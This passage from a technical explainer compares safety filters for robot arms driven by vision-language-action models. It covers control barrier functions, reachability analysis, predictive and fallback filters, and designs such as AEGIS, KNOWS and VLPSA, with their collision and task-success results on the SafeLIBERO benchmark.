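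From this position, the arm could still stop in time, because full braking stops it within 6.25 cm and it has 10 cm. But 20 cm from the boundary, the same rule allows 1 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 25 cm. The gripper would cross the 2 cm margin and hit the glass at about 0.35 m/s, even though every command until braking began was within the speed limit.

*Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) warns against assuming direct control of velocity, which is similar to assuming unlimited force because an instant change of speed would require infinite force. The shortcut may work for slow movements, but safety then depends on how well the filter is tuned. This is a practical concern for VLA models, many of which output changes of position and leave the forces to lower-level controllers.

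The repair is to subtract the stopping distance from the clearance:

$$h = d - 0.02 - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With $a = 2$ m/s², this $h$ is non-negative exactly when an approaching gripper can still stop before the boundary. At 12 cm from the glass, the gripper can approach at no more than $\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 0.10} \approx 0.63$ m/s. The new barrier is valid because full braking always satisfies the condition. During full braking, the gripper's clearance and stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so $\dot{h} = 0$.

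| Clearance to the boundary | Limit from distance alone | Distance needed to stop from that speed | Limit with braking included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0.20 m/s | 1 cm | 0.40 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.50 m/s | 6.25 cm | 0.63 m/s |
| 16 cm | 0.80 m/s | 16 cm | 0.80 m/s |
| 20 cm | 1.00 m/s | 25 cm | 0.89 m/s |
| 30 cm | 1.50 m/s | 56 cm | 1.10 m/s |

The old rule was too cautious near the glass and too permissive beyond 16 cm. The last column shows the highest speeds in the new safe set, at which the arm must brake as hard as it can. The filter normally intervenes earlier. With $\alpha = 5$ and 10 cm of clearance, it makes a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s brake at 1.25 m/s² or more.

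Other machines use the same correction. In a 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues, a lane-keeping system lets a car drift at most 0.9 metres from the centre of its lane, and its barrier subtracts the sideways distance the car needs to stop drifting. Their first cruise-control barrier ignored the car's acceleration limits, and the simulated car exceeded them, so they built a second barrier that included them. *Multi-Agent Obstacle Avoidance using Velocity Obstacles and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies the gripper's formula to moving obstacles, replacing $v$ with the closing speed.

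People are harder to allow for because they can accelerate too. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (November 2026) proves that a single barrier condition always has a solution when the largest acceleration it can require is no more than the robot can produce in its weakest direction. If the obstacle is a person, the required acceleration includes the person's acceleration. If a hand could accelerate toward the gripper at 1.5 m/s², only 0.5 of the gripper's 2 m/s² would be left for braking. At 10 cm of clearance, the highest safe closing speed would drop from 0.63 to 0.32 m/s.

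### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

The braking formula works because the gripper moves along a line and can stop. An arm with seven joints also has to keep its elbow clear of the glass, and an aeroplane can't stop in flight. For such machines, engineers may not be able to write down a valid barrier by hand.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes one by working backward from failure. The computer lays a grid over all possible states and gives each state $s$ a safety margin $\ell(s)$, such as the distance to the glass minus 2 cm. It then applies the following rule repeatedly, where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows if the machine takes action $a$:

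$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

A state keeps a non-negative value only if it is safe now and some action leads to another state with a non-negative value. The first pass finds states from which every action leads immediately to failure. Later passes find states from which failure is also unavoidable but takes more steps. Once the values stop changing, the states with $V \ge 0$ form the maximal safe set, the largest set any filter could enforce under the same assumptions. For the gripper, the calculation would reproduce the braking formula. ShieldVLA's training method uses a neural network to estimate a similar value.

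The method can also allow for disturbances, such as wind or a slippery floor, by assuming the worst one within stated bounds at every moment. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) explains that the finished value function can then serve as the barrier in a filter that makes the smallest correction.

The obstacle is the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, the gripper's distance and speed need 10,000 grid points. Six variables need a trillion, and the 14 positions and speeds of a seven-joint arm need $10^{28}$. In 2021, Chen and colleagues put the usual limit at four state variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, a 2026 dissertation, puts it at roughly five or six and adds that even small problems take seconds to minutes. Engineers therefore mostly run the calculation in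 advance, which is a problem in a kitchen, where someone may put down another glass at any moment.

Researchers have found partial ways around this. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) starts with a rule-of-thumb barrier and updates it until the calculation converges. DeepReach, which *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) builds on, replaces the grid with a neural network. Such networks can handle many more variables, but Nakamura and colleagues note that the networks lack formal guarantees. A network's estimate can be slightly too high where the machine is about to become unsafe.

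### Predictive filters

A predictive filter avoids computing a large safe set. At each step it looks for a short plan that begins with an action close to the nominal one and ends somewhere known to be safe. Schoellig and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}} \|u_0 - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$$

subject to three requirements: the planned states follow the equations of motion, every step respects the safety limits, and the state after $T$ steps lies in a terminal safe set $\mathcal{S}_f$. This terminal set can be small and simple. For the gripper, it could be "standing still outside the margin". The machine carries out only the first action, and then the filter plans again.

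The guarantee comes from the unused part of the filter's last valid plan. If the filter finds a valid plan at one step, the rest of that plan still leads to the terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. A valid plan therefore exists at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. If the solver fails to find a new plan, the filter can follow the old one, as in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018).

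Planning ahead requires more computation while the machine is running than a barrier filter does. Stopping from 0.63 m/s takes the gripper about 0.32 seconds, or 16 steps of 20 milliseconds. For a seven-joint arm, a plan of that length contains 112 numbers, whereas a barrier filter chooses only seven. The plan still grows far more slowly than a Hamilton-Jacobi grid. But when the equations of motion are nonlinear, the planning problem is nonconvex, and a solver may take too long or miss a solution that exists.

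*A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (November 2026) shows how engineers can build such a planner for a real machine. Every plan must end in a state from which the loader can stop before reaching an obstacle. To allow for errors in the equations of motion, the researchers compared predicted and measured positions in recorded runs and enlarged each obstacle by the biggest difference. The margin is sensible, but the proof holds only if future errors stay within it, and a heavier load or wetter ground could produce a bigger error.

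Such errors can leave a predictive filter with no valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a recovery mechanism that solves a second planning problem. This problem always has a solution because it permits constraint violations but penalises them. The mechanism guides the machine back to states where the original filter works.

### Switching to a fallback controller

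Another method needs no optimisation. The filter simulates the machine taking the nominal action and then switching to a fixed fallback controller. If the simulated run stays safe, the filter allows the nominal action. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over immediately. This is the old Simplex design with a precise switching rule, and its proof follows the same reasoning as the predictive filter's.

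The fallback controller determines how much freedom the performance controller has. If the fallback can only brake, the filter rejects every state from which the robot would have to swerve. Chen and colleagues found that with a good fallback, the certified set can come close to the maximal one in many practical problems. They also showed how to turn the simulated fallback run into a barrier whose quadratic program always has a solution. However, the filter must then calculate how the whole run would change if the current state were slightly different, which takes a lot of computation for complicated machines.

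Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoid that calculation by mixing the two commands:

$$u = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{\text{nom}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{fallback}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ is the smallest safety margin along the simulated fallback run, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how early the mixing begins. Far from danger, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the nominal command passes almost unchanged. At the boundary, $\lambda = 1$ and the fallback controller has full control.

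This filter was tested on a modified F-16 fighter whose equations of motion have eight state variables, too many for a typical Hamilton-Jacobi grid. The fallback was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights in September 2024, the filter supervised a human pilot in 14 test scenarios, including deliberate attempts to break the limits. In one, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them.

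This is a good practical test of the claim that the nominal commands don't matter. It is weak statistical evidence on its own, since 14 successes in independent trials would rule out only failure rates above about 19%. Singletary and colleagues count every scenario as a success, but when a pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured g-force exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g. The filter's command had stayed within the limit, and its simplified equations predicted no overshoot.

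*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies the switching idea to robot models that output action chunks, including VLA models. Its filter turns each chunk into a smooth path. Up to 1,000 times per second, it checks whether the robot could safely follow the next short stretch of the path and then stop along it, wherever a nearby person or object could move in that time. If the check fails, the robot carries out the last stopping motion that passed.

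Staying on the path helps in practice because it keeps the robot in situations that resemble the model's training data. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the robot succeeded 69% of the time with this filter set to allow no contact, 4% with a barrier filter and 91% with no filter. The barrier result comes from one implementation, so it is stronger evidence of the danger of pushing an imitation-trained model off its path than of how barrier filters perform in general.

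Switching to a fallback can also interfere with a task. Nakamura and colleagues compared two learned filters, neither with a formal guarantee, on a real robot arm picking up an open bag. The filter that switched to a fallback kept the contents from spilling but stopped the arm from lifting the bag. The arm completed the task safely in 38% of trials with that filter and in 80% with the other, which made small corrections.

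### What each method needs

Every method needs equations of motion. The other requirements differ:

| Method | What else engineers must supply | Work at each step | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built barrier | A valid function $h$ | A small quadratic program | Finding a valid $h$ for a complicated machine |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The failure states and bounds on disturbances | Looking up stored values, plus a small program if it corrects actions | Advance computation grows exponentially, with a practical limit of about six state variables |
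| Predictive filter | The safety limits and a small terminal safe set | Planning several steps ahead | Solving the problem in time |
| Fallback switching | The safety limits, a fallback controller and a small set it keeps safe | Simulating the fallback controller | A poor fallback makes the filter too restrictive |

The exact Hamilton-Jacobi method is hard to use for a robot arm among objects that people keep moving. The other three methods are more practical because they can take in new obstacle positions while the robot is running. Of these, a barrier filter needs the least computation, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because a program with an invalid $h$ may work normally until the arm moves too fast.

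### The conditions behind every proof

Whichever method engineers choose, the guarantee holds only if all of the following are true:

1. The machine starts inside the safe set. A barrier filter pushes a machine that starts outside back toward the set, but the theorem doesn't rule out a collision on the way.
2. The filter has the correct state, or the error stays within a bound that the proof allows for. If the camera places the glass 3 cm too far away, the gripper can touch it while the calculated $h$ is still positive.
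3. The equations of motion are correct, again within a stated bound. If a heavy pan reduces the gripper's braking to 1.5 m/s², stopping from 0.63 m/s takes about 13 cm, and the glass is only 12 cm away.
4. The motors can deliver every correction the filter may require. The first gripper barrier failed this condition, because it needed 2.5 m/s² of braking from motors that could provide 2.
5. The program has a solution in every safe state, and the solver finds it or has a valid earlier plan to use. Limits that are easy to satisfy separately can conflict, for example when there is a glass on one side of the gripper and a moving hand on the other.
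6. The filter runs on time. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) includes the length of the control cycle in its safe distance, because the robot keeps moving until the next check. Even if the gripper doesn't speed up between checks, a 20-millisecond cycle lowers its limit at 12 cm from 0.63 to 0.59 m/s. If the filter checked only once per one-second chunk, the limit would be about 0.10 m/s.
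7. The safe set describes the real danger. The gripper's barrier measures only the distance from the gripper to the glass, so the arm can satisfy it perfectly and still knock the glass over with its elbow.

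## How is a filter attached to a vision-language-action model?

A formal filter needs positions, shapes and speeds. A VLA model takes in pixels and outputs movements, and its output doesn't include the locations of objects such as a glass. Before a filter can check an action, another component has to turn camera images into shapes at known places in the room.

That component also has to identify which shapes to avoid. If the task is to put a bowl in the sink, the gripper must touch the bowl but not the glass beside it, and in a depth image both are lumps on a counter. A filter that avoided every lump would prevent the gripper from grasping the bowl. *VLSA* describes these problems as two gaps, one between images and geometry and one between instructions and hazards. Its filter, AEGIS, first appeared in December 2025 and addresses both. The paper presents it as the first combination of control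 barrier functions with a VLA model.

### AEGIS from image to action

AEGIS locates one obstacle when the task begins and then checks every action, 20 times per second in simulation. With a red milk carton standing near the bowl, it works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, which reads images and text and answers in text, receives the instruction and a camera image. The prompt asks for the single most critical obstacle, by colour and type, preferably from a prepared list. The answer is a short name such as "Red milk carton".
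2. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes, draws boxes around the candidates. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence score.
3. Depth images give the distance to each pixel in the box, which turns the pixel into a point in space. If the camera's focal length is 600 pixels, for example, a pixel 120 to the right of the image's centre at a depth of 1 metre lies 20 cm to the right of the camera's axis. AEGIS merges points from two viewpoints, because one camera sees only the near side of the carton.
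4. A cleaning step removes points outside the workspace, discards the 20% that are farthest from the centre of the cloud, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
5. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, with semi-axes of 6, 12 and 11 cm, encloses the gripper and turns with it.
6. For each nominal action, a barrier program compares the two ellipsoids and makes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition.

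The distance between two ellipsoids has no simple formula, so AEGIS measures the gap along one direction at a time. In slightly simpler notation than the paper's, the gap along a direction $n$ of length 1, pointing from the obstacle toward the gripper, is

$$h(n) = n\cdot(p - q) - r_p(n) - r_q(n)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the centres of the gripper's and the obstacle's ellipsoids, and $r_p(n)$ and $r_q(n)$ are the distances the two ellipsoids extend from their centres along $n$. For an ellipsoid with semi-axes $a$, $b$ and $c$, that distance is $\sqrt{(a n_1)^2 + (b n_2)^2 + (c n_3)^2}$, where $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ are the components of $n$ along the three axes. If $h(n)$ is positive for any direction at all, a flat plane fits between the two ellipsoids and they can't be touching. The direction with the largest gap gives the true distance. AEGIS treats $n$ as an extra variable and keeps turning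 it toward that direction as the arm moves.

Suppose the carton's ellipsoid extends 5 cm sideways, the gripper's narrow side faces it, and the centres are 16 cm apart. The gap is $16 - 6 - 5 = 5$ cm. If the gripper turns so that its 12 cm axis points at the carton, the gap becomes $-1$ cm, although the gripper's centre hasn't moved. A barrier for a gripper that can turn therefore has to limit rotation as well as movement. *VLSA* tests one version that does this and a simpler one for tasks in which the gripper doesn't turn.

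AEGIS sets $\alpha$ to 10 per second, and a command of 1 moves the simulated gripper at 0.2 m/s. At that speed, a straight approach violates the barrier condition only when the gap is under 2 cm, so the filter leaves most of the movement unchanged. The optimization program has a single linear constraint and takes about 0.36 milliseconds per action.

### What the AEGIS theorem assumes

Theorem 1 in *VLSA* guarantees that no part of the end-effector (the gripper assembly at the end of the arm) will collide with the obstacle. It states three assumptions:

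- The safety assessment is accurate, so the vision-language model has named the right object and the detector has found it.
- The filtering of the point cloud is precise.
- The representation of the obstacle is complete, so that the two ellipsoids strictly enclose the obstacle and the end-effector.

The proof also relies on the usual conditions for a barrier filter: the robot starts with a plane separating the ellipsoids, the program always has a solution, the solver enforces it at every moment, and the gripper moves at the commanded speed. The obstacle must also stay where it was when AEGIS fitted the ellipsoid.

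Given all this, the barrier condition keeps the ellipsoids apart. Each object is inside its ellipsoid, so the objects stay apart too.

The argument is sound, but most of the difficulty is in its three stated assumptions, which amount to assuming that perception works. AEGIS has no proof of that. Its cleaning step, which discards the farthest 20% of points, can break the third assumption. Those points may be stray measurements, or they may be the handle of a mug, which can then stick out of the ellipsoid. *VLSA* lists overly aggressive filtering among the causes of the collisions that remained in its tests. The theorem also covers only one obstacle and only the gripper, so it would still hold if the robot knocked over a second carton.

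### Deciding what to avoid

A filter can identify the one object the robot is supposed to touch and avoid everything else, instead of naming the obstacle. This is a safer default because the robot also avoids objects that nobody thought of as hazards. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter called KNOWS that works this way and gets the target from inside the VLA model.

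π0.5 is a transformer, a type of neural network whose layers contain many attention heads. Each head calculates weights that control how much one part of the input contributes to another part of the calculation. When the model generates actions, a head's weights over the patches of the camera image form a rough heat map. Park and colleagues recorded every head during four episodes and looked for one whose weights fell on the object that mattered at that moment, such as the bowl during reaching and the sink during placing. They chose head 3 in layer 12 and used it in all their main tests.

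At every step, KNOWS adds up the attention each object has received over the last several steps and divides it by the area the object covers in the image, so that an object doesn't score highest just because it is large. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by a set margin, KNOWS removes the highest-scoring object from the list of obstacles. Otherwise, every object counts as an obstacle, including the bowl. Reading the head takes 0.8 milliseconds because the model has already done most of the calculation.

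The weakness of this design is that the filter gets its target from the model it is supposed to check. If the model mistakenly reaches for the glass, the head will probably mark the glass as the target, and the filter will stop protecting it. Park and colleagues compared early attention on the correct object between successes and failures in 80 long tasks. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher attention score 89% of the time. They reasonably suggest using this score to predict whether the model will succeed, but the result also suggests that the target estimate is less reliable when the model is going wrong. Kim and colleagues advise that a guardrail should share no parameters with the model, which would rule this design out. Comparing the head's choice with the written instruction might catch some of the errors.

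*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) detects obstacles without identifying them as objects. On the real robot, two laser scanners and two stereo cameras fill in a three-dimensional map of 1 cm cells, and any occupied cell counts as an obstacle. A detector then finds the objects to pick up and the objects to place things in, and the filter clears those regions of the map so that the robot can touch them. The filter also has to remove the arm from the map, because otherwise the robot would try to avoid its own arm.

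In Tölle and colleagues' experiments with π0, a person chose the objects by drawing boxes around them in the camera images before each run. SAM2, a segmentation model, traced their outlines, and depth data turned the outlines into three-dimensional boxes. Relying on a person avoids a language model's mistakes, but someone has to draw the boxes for every new scene.

A filter can also run without explicit geometry. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) describes such a filter for mobile robots. During training, a barrier filter with privileged information acts as the teacher for a filter that takes only colour images as input. The trained filter needs no map or estimate of obstacle positions. But it only approximates its teacher, so the teacher's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it, and extending the method to unseen environments is still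 future work.

### Keeping up with objects that move

AEGIS keeps its ellipsoid where the carton was at the start. If someone slides the carton 20 cm to the left, the filter still protects the old position. Repeating the whole procedure at every step would be too slow. A robot that acts 20 times per second has 50 milliseconds per action. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, timed a similar procedure on a laptop, where naming the hazard took about 1.1 seconds and detecting it took almost half a second.

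KNOWS uses a faster segmentation model, which outlines every object at each step. The filter moves each ellipsoid to the new centre of its object but keeps the shape it fitted at the start. If the arm blocks the view of an object, its ellipsoid stays at the last known position. If the tracker may have confused two objects, KNOWS compares their colours. Together, these steps take 49.3 milliseconds, which barely fits in the time available. Park and colleagues ran the VLA model on a separate graphics processor.

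Agarwal's filter, developed at Purdue University, starts with the same steps as AEGIS but then follows the hazard by optical flow, which tracks small patches of an image from one frame to the next. The filter selects a grid of pixels on the hazard, measures how far each has moved since the start, and takes the median. A single camera's image gives the direction to the hazard but not the distance, so the tracker assumes the hazard stays at its original height. This works for a glass sliding along a counter but fails if somebody lifts the glass.

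The tracker runs on every fifth step, or four times per second. A hazard moving at 5 cm/s, the speed in Agarwal's simulations, travels 1.25 cm between updates. Each update takes about 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while one run of the detector takes about 148 times as long.

Wilkinson and colleagues rebuild their barrier from the latest map 40 times per second, and the filter checks the arm's movement 150 times per second. Their barrier condition also includes a term for how fast the barrier changes as obstacles move. KNOWS and Agarwal's program lack this term, so they treat the hazard as stationary between updates.

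### Protecting more than the gripper

Many VLA models command only the gripper's movement, and AEGIS and KNOWS protect only the gripper. The rest of the arm is harder to protect because the command doesn't determine how it will move. Six numbers describe the gripper's position and orientation, but the arms in these simulations have seven joints, so the elbow can swing sideways while the gripper stays still.

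Agarwal covers part of the arm with five ellipsoids. Three overlap along the forearm, and the other two cover the gripper and wrist. The elbow and upper arm have none. Each ellipsoid adds one inequality to the barrier program. The filter predicts the forearm's movement from the smallest joint speeds that would produce the commanded gripper movement. The simulated arm's own controller can use different speeds, so this prediction is only an estimate.

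The barrier conditions guarantee that the modelled arm stays safe if the hazard is stationary, its shape and the robot's state are known exactly, the robot starts in a safe state, and a permitted action always exists and takes effect continuously. The real system doesn't fully meet these assumptions, so Agarwal treats its lower collision rate as an experimental result.

Wilkinson and colleagues avoid leaving the elbow undetermined by choosing the speeds of all seven joints directly. They treat the model's action chunk as a path for the gripper, which the filter follows as closely as the safety constraints allow. To protect the whole arm, they spread sample points over its surface and apply the barrier condition at every point. They also enlarge each obstacle by the spacing of the points so that no obstacle can slip between two points.

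Their barrier comes from Poisson's equation, which physicists use for steady temperatures and electric fields:

$$\nabla^2 h = f \ \text{ in free space, with } f < 0, \qquad h = 0 \ \text{ on every obstacle's surface}$$

Here $\nabla^2 h$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $h$ in the three directions of space. The solution is like the settled temperature of air that is heated evenly while the surface of every obstacle is held at zero degrees. It is zero at the obstacles and positive everywhere between them. In one dimension, with walls at $x = 0$ and $x = L$ and $f = -2$, the solution is $h = x(L - x)$. Its slope at the walls has magnitude $L$, so it meets the requirement that a barrier's slope be nonzero at the boundary.

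This method produces one smooth barrier for any arrangement of clutter. It can represent the hollow inside of a bowl, which an ellipsoid would fill in. But it requires a lot of computation. Updating a grid of 1 cm cells over a cube 2.4 metres wide took 262 milliseconds, even on a powerful graphics card. Wilkinson and colleagues instead use 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells for a half-metre cube around the task, which takes 8.5 milliseconds. At each point the filter uses the larger of the two barrier values. This is safe because a coarse cell counts as occupied if any fine cell inside it is, so the coarse grid never marks an occupied place as free.

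VLPSA also protects whatever the robot is holding. When the gripper picks up a banana, the filter adds sample points around the banana and treats it as part of the arm. Wilkinson and colleagues prove that the arm and the banana will both avoid collisions if the banana stays fixed in the grip, stays inside the volume the points enclose, and starts clear of all obstacles. The last condition fails at pickup because the banana is still touching the table, so the method then relies on the barrier condition to push the arm back into the safe set.

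### Redefining the action

Tölle and colleagues protect key parts of the arm with spheres and keep each sphere outside the boxes around the obstacles. Their layer, ATACOM, is short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". The filters above look for the permitted action closest to the model's. ATACOM changes what the model's numbers mean, so that any numbers the model produces describe a permitted movement:

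$$u = B(s)\,u_{\text{nom}} + d(s) + e(s)$$

Here $u_{\text{nom}}$ is the model's output and $u$ is the action the robot carries out. Each column of the matrix $B(s)$ is a small movement that keeps the constraints satisfied when the robot is in state $s$, and the model's output determines how much of each movement to make. To handle limits such as "at least this far from the box", ATACOM adds a variable that records how much room is left and can shrink toward zero but not past it. The drift term $d(s)$ compensates for motion that the action doesn't control. The error term $e(s)$ acts only when a disturbance has pushed the robot past a limit, and it brings the robot back.

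ATACOM needs the robot's state, equations of motion in which the action enters linearly, and constraints that can be written as smooth functions. Tölle and colleagues argue that the first two requirements are mild for most robot arms, because the arm's other controllers already use that information, but they acknowledge that the third is demanding. The constraints can cover obstacles, joint limits, the edges of the workspace and collisions between parts of the arm.

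Changing the meaning of the model's numbers could easily make a model trained on ordinary commands perform poorly. Engineers can choose $B(s)$ to keep each number's meaning as close to usual as possible, which is why the layer worked with π0 without retraining. π0 produced actions 15 times per second, and the layer recalculated $B(s)$ 60 times per second as the arm moved.

### Constraints inside the action generator

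A filter placed after the model usually corrects one action without accounting for the rest of the chunk. The correction can also put the robot in a state that was rare in the model's training data. *VLSA* reports that AEGIS sometimes lifted the gripper unusually high to clear an obstacle, after which the model behaved erratically and couldn't return to its task.

One remedy is to apply the constraints while the model is still generating the chunk. The ten-step refinement that π0.5 uses for this is called flow matching. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, add a safety check after each refinement step:

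1. Add up the movements in the unfinished chunk to predict the gripper's next ten positions.
2. Calculate the clearance $B_j$ at each position.
3. Check that $B_j \ge (1-\gamma)B_{j-1}$, where $\gamma = 0.9$, so no single action uses up more than 90% of the remaining clearance.
4. If the check fails, find the smallest change to the whole chunk that passes it, and give the corrected chunk to the network for the next refinement step.

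This has two advantages over correcting a finished action. First, the correction can start early and be spread over several actions. If the gripper has to be 4 cm farther to the left by the tenth action, the smallest overall change is 4 mm in each of the ten actions, whereas a filter that checks one action at a time may not react until the gripper is close to the obstacle. Second, the network can adjust the rest of the chunk to fit the correction, so the finished chunk is more like what it learned from demonstrations. In English and colleagues' tests, the largest gain over AEGIS was in completing long tasks.

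Sinaei, Wu and Ebeigbe (2026), in *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, use a similar method on a small real arm, with barriers such as a plane above the table. They combine the barrier values for the whole chunk into one smooth function. In its usual form, this function is

$$h_{\text{all}} = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\kappa h_i}$$

The soft minimum is never larger than the smallest $h_i$, so if it is positive, every action in the chunk passes. For a chunk of $N$ actions, it is also at most $\ln(N)/\kappa$ below the smallest $h_i$. With 50 actions and $\kappa = 1000$ per metre, this adds at most 4 mm of extra safety margin.

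In the early steps, an unfinished chunk is mostly noise, so a filter that corrects it then may be working from a predicted path that is nothing like the final one. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Generation with Execution* argues that planners that repeatedly correct noisy paths use a lot of computation and introduce distribution shift. *SafeFlowMatcher*, also a path planner, corrects a path only after generating it in full. English and colleagues correct at every step, including the last, so the network can't undo the final correction.

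Neither flow-matching method for VLA models retrains the network, but both require engineers to run their own code between the refinement steps. Engineers can do this with an openly available model like π0.5, but generally not with one they reach through a company's online service. The methods also don't work unchanged on the original OpenVLA, which predicts tokens and has no refinement steps. KNOWS applies its correction outside the model but takes the target from one of the model's attention heads, so Park and colleagues' description of the model as a black box is only partly accurate. AEGIS, Agarwal's shield, VLPSA and ATACOM need only the model's output.

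Constraints inside the generator also rely on older information. English and colleagues' robot carries out all ten actions before the next check, which takes half a second at 20 actions per second. AEGIS and Agarwal's shield check each action against the arm's current position. Wilkinson and colleagues make the same objection to any safety mechanism that works only on chunks, because it responds poorly when an obstacle enters the workspace. Sinaei and colleagues guarantee that the chunk satisfies the barrier as the network refines it, but this guarantee covers only the plan, which the arm still has to follow. For a robot working near people, it would make sense to use both a constraint inside the generator to produce a good path and a fast filter after it to handle changes.

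Developers can also prepare the model for a filter's corrections. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) trains the model on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that it can continue after the filter pushes the robot off its original path. Römer and colleagues' braking filter avoids this problem by keeping the robot on its path, but it can't steer the robot around an obstacle.

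### How the designs compare

The designs differ most in what happens when no action satisfies every constraint. KNOWS stops the arm, which is sensible beside a stationary glass but may not help if the obstacle is moving toward the arm. Agarwal's shield carries out the nominal action and logs the event, so it stops protecting when the constraints are hardest to satisfy. Adding a braking routine would be an easy improvement, though braking wouldn't always prevent a collision.

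| Design | Where the obstacle comes from | Parts protected | Updates to the obstacle estimate | If no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | A vision-language model names one object; a detector and depth images locate it | Gripper | None after the start | No fallback described |
| KNOWS | Every tracked object except the target, which an attention head identifies | Gripper | Position 20 times per second; shape fixed | Emergency stop |
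| Multi-link shield (Agarwal) | As in AEGIS | Gripper, wrist and forearm | Position 4 times per second; shape fixed | Carries out the nominal action and logs it |
| VLPSA | Every occupied cell of a 3D map, except the targets and the robot | Whole arm and any held object | 40 times per second on the real robot | No fallback described |
| ATACOM | Boxes that a person draws, plus limits written in advance | Key parts of the arm, covered by spheres | None described after the start | No separate fallback; an error term pushes the robot back after a violation |
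| Constrained flow matching (English and colleagues) | Exact positions from the simulator | Gripper | None described; checks each ten-action chunk during generation | No fallback described |
| Barrier-enhanced flow matching (Sinaei and colleagues) | Planes and spheres that engineers define | Gripper | None described | No fallback described |

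## What happens to collisions and to the task when the filter is switched on?

In the most widely used simulated test, π0.5 disturbs an obstacle in about 80% of episodes without a filter. Filters built for VLA models reduce that to between about 3% and 31%, depending on the filter and on what counts as a collision. But even with the best of these filters, the robot finishes its task without a collision only about 60% of the time, because in many of the episodes where it avoids a collision, it never completes the task.

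### SafeLIBERO

Most of the evidence comes from SafeLIBERO, a benchmark that *VLSA* introduced together with AEGIS. SafeLIBERO adds household objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark in which the arm rarely hits anything. Each task has two versions. In Level I the obstacle stands close to the object the robot has to pick up, and in Level II it stands in the path of the movement. Each of the 32 resulting scenes runs 50 times with the objects in random positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

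An episode lasts at most 300 actions, or 15 seconds at 20 actions per second, except in the longest tasks, which get 550 actions. A collision doesn't end the episode, so the robot can knock over a milk carton and still complete the task. The benchmark's code adds up how far the obstacle has moved along each of the three axes and flags a collision if the total ever exceeds 1 mm.

The designers deliberately put an obstacle in the robot's way, so these collision rates are much higher than in ordinary use. They are more useful for measuring how often a filter fails to prevent a collision when there is something to hit.

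In the first set of tests, the gripper could move but not rotate. π0.5 alone avoided a collision in 18.69% of episodes, and AEGIS raised this to 77.85%. Task success also rose, from 50.88% to 68.13%. When the gripper could also rotate, which is how π0.5 normally works, collision avoidance rose from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%.

*VLSA* attributes the improvement in task success to avoiding collisions, which often ruin the task too, for example when a toppled obstacle hides the target from the camera. On the long tasks, with rotation allowed, however, the filter lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%.

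### Three reruns

Other researchers have since tested AEGIS and got results close to the original ones. In Agarwal's rerun at Purdue, π0.5 collided in 83.44% of the 1,600 episodes without a filter and in 30.75% with AEGIS, compared with the 31.1% implied by the original full-movement test. Agarwal's own shield, which also covers the wrist and forearm, reduced the collision rate to 27.00%.

That comparison mixes several differences between the two systems. To isolate the effect of covering more of the arm, Agarwal ran the same perception and controller twice, once protecting only the gripper and once protecting the wrist and forearm too. With the added protection, collisions fell from 31.31% to 25.19%. Task success also fell, from 65.62% to 61.62%, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

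Wilkinson and colleagues reran AEGIS under different test conditions: they ran every controller 100 times per second, named the obstacle using the simulator's labels instead of a vision-language model, and tried to exclude false contacts. On its own, π0.5 avoided collisions in 23.1% of episodes. This rose to 73.0% with AEGIS and 91.2% with VLPSA, their own filter. Much of VLPSA's advantage came from protecting whatever the robot was holding. Without that feature, the robot avoided collisions in 76.7% of episodes.

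SafeLIBERO's scoring overstates the safety of some filters because it checks only the one obstacle the designers added. A robot that steers around an added carton but sweeps a plate aside still passes. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) instead checks every object that the task doesn't require the robot to touch, and raises the threshold from 1 mm to 10 mm. By this standard, π0.5 was safe in 21.25% of episodes on its own and 70.87% with AEGIS.

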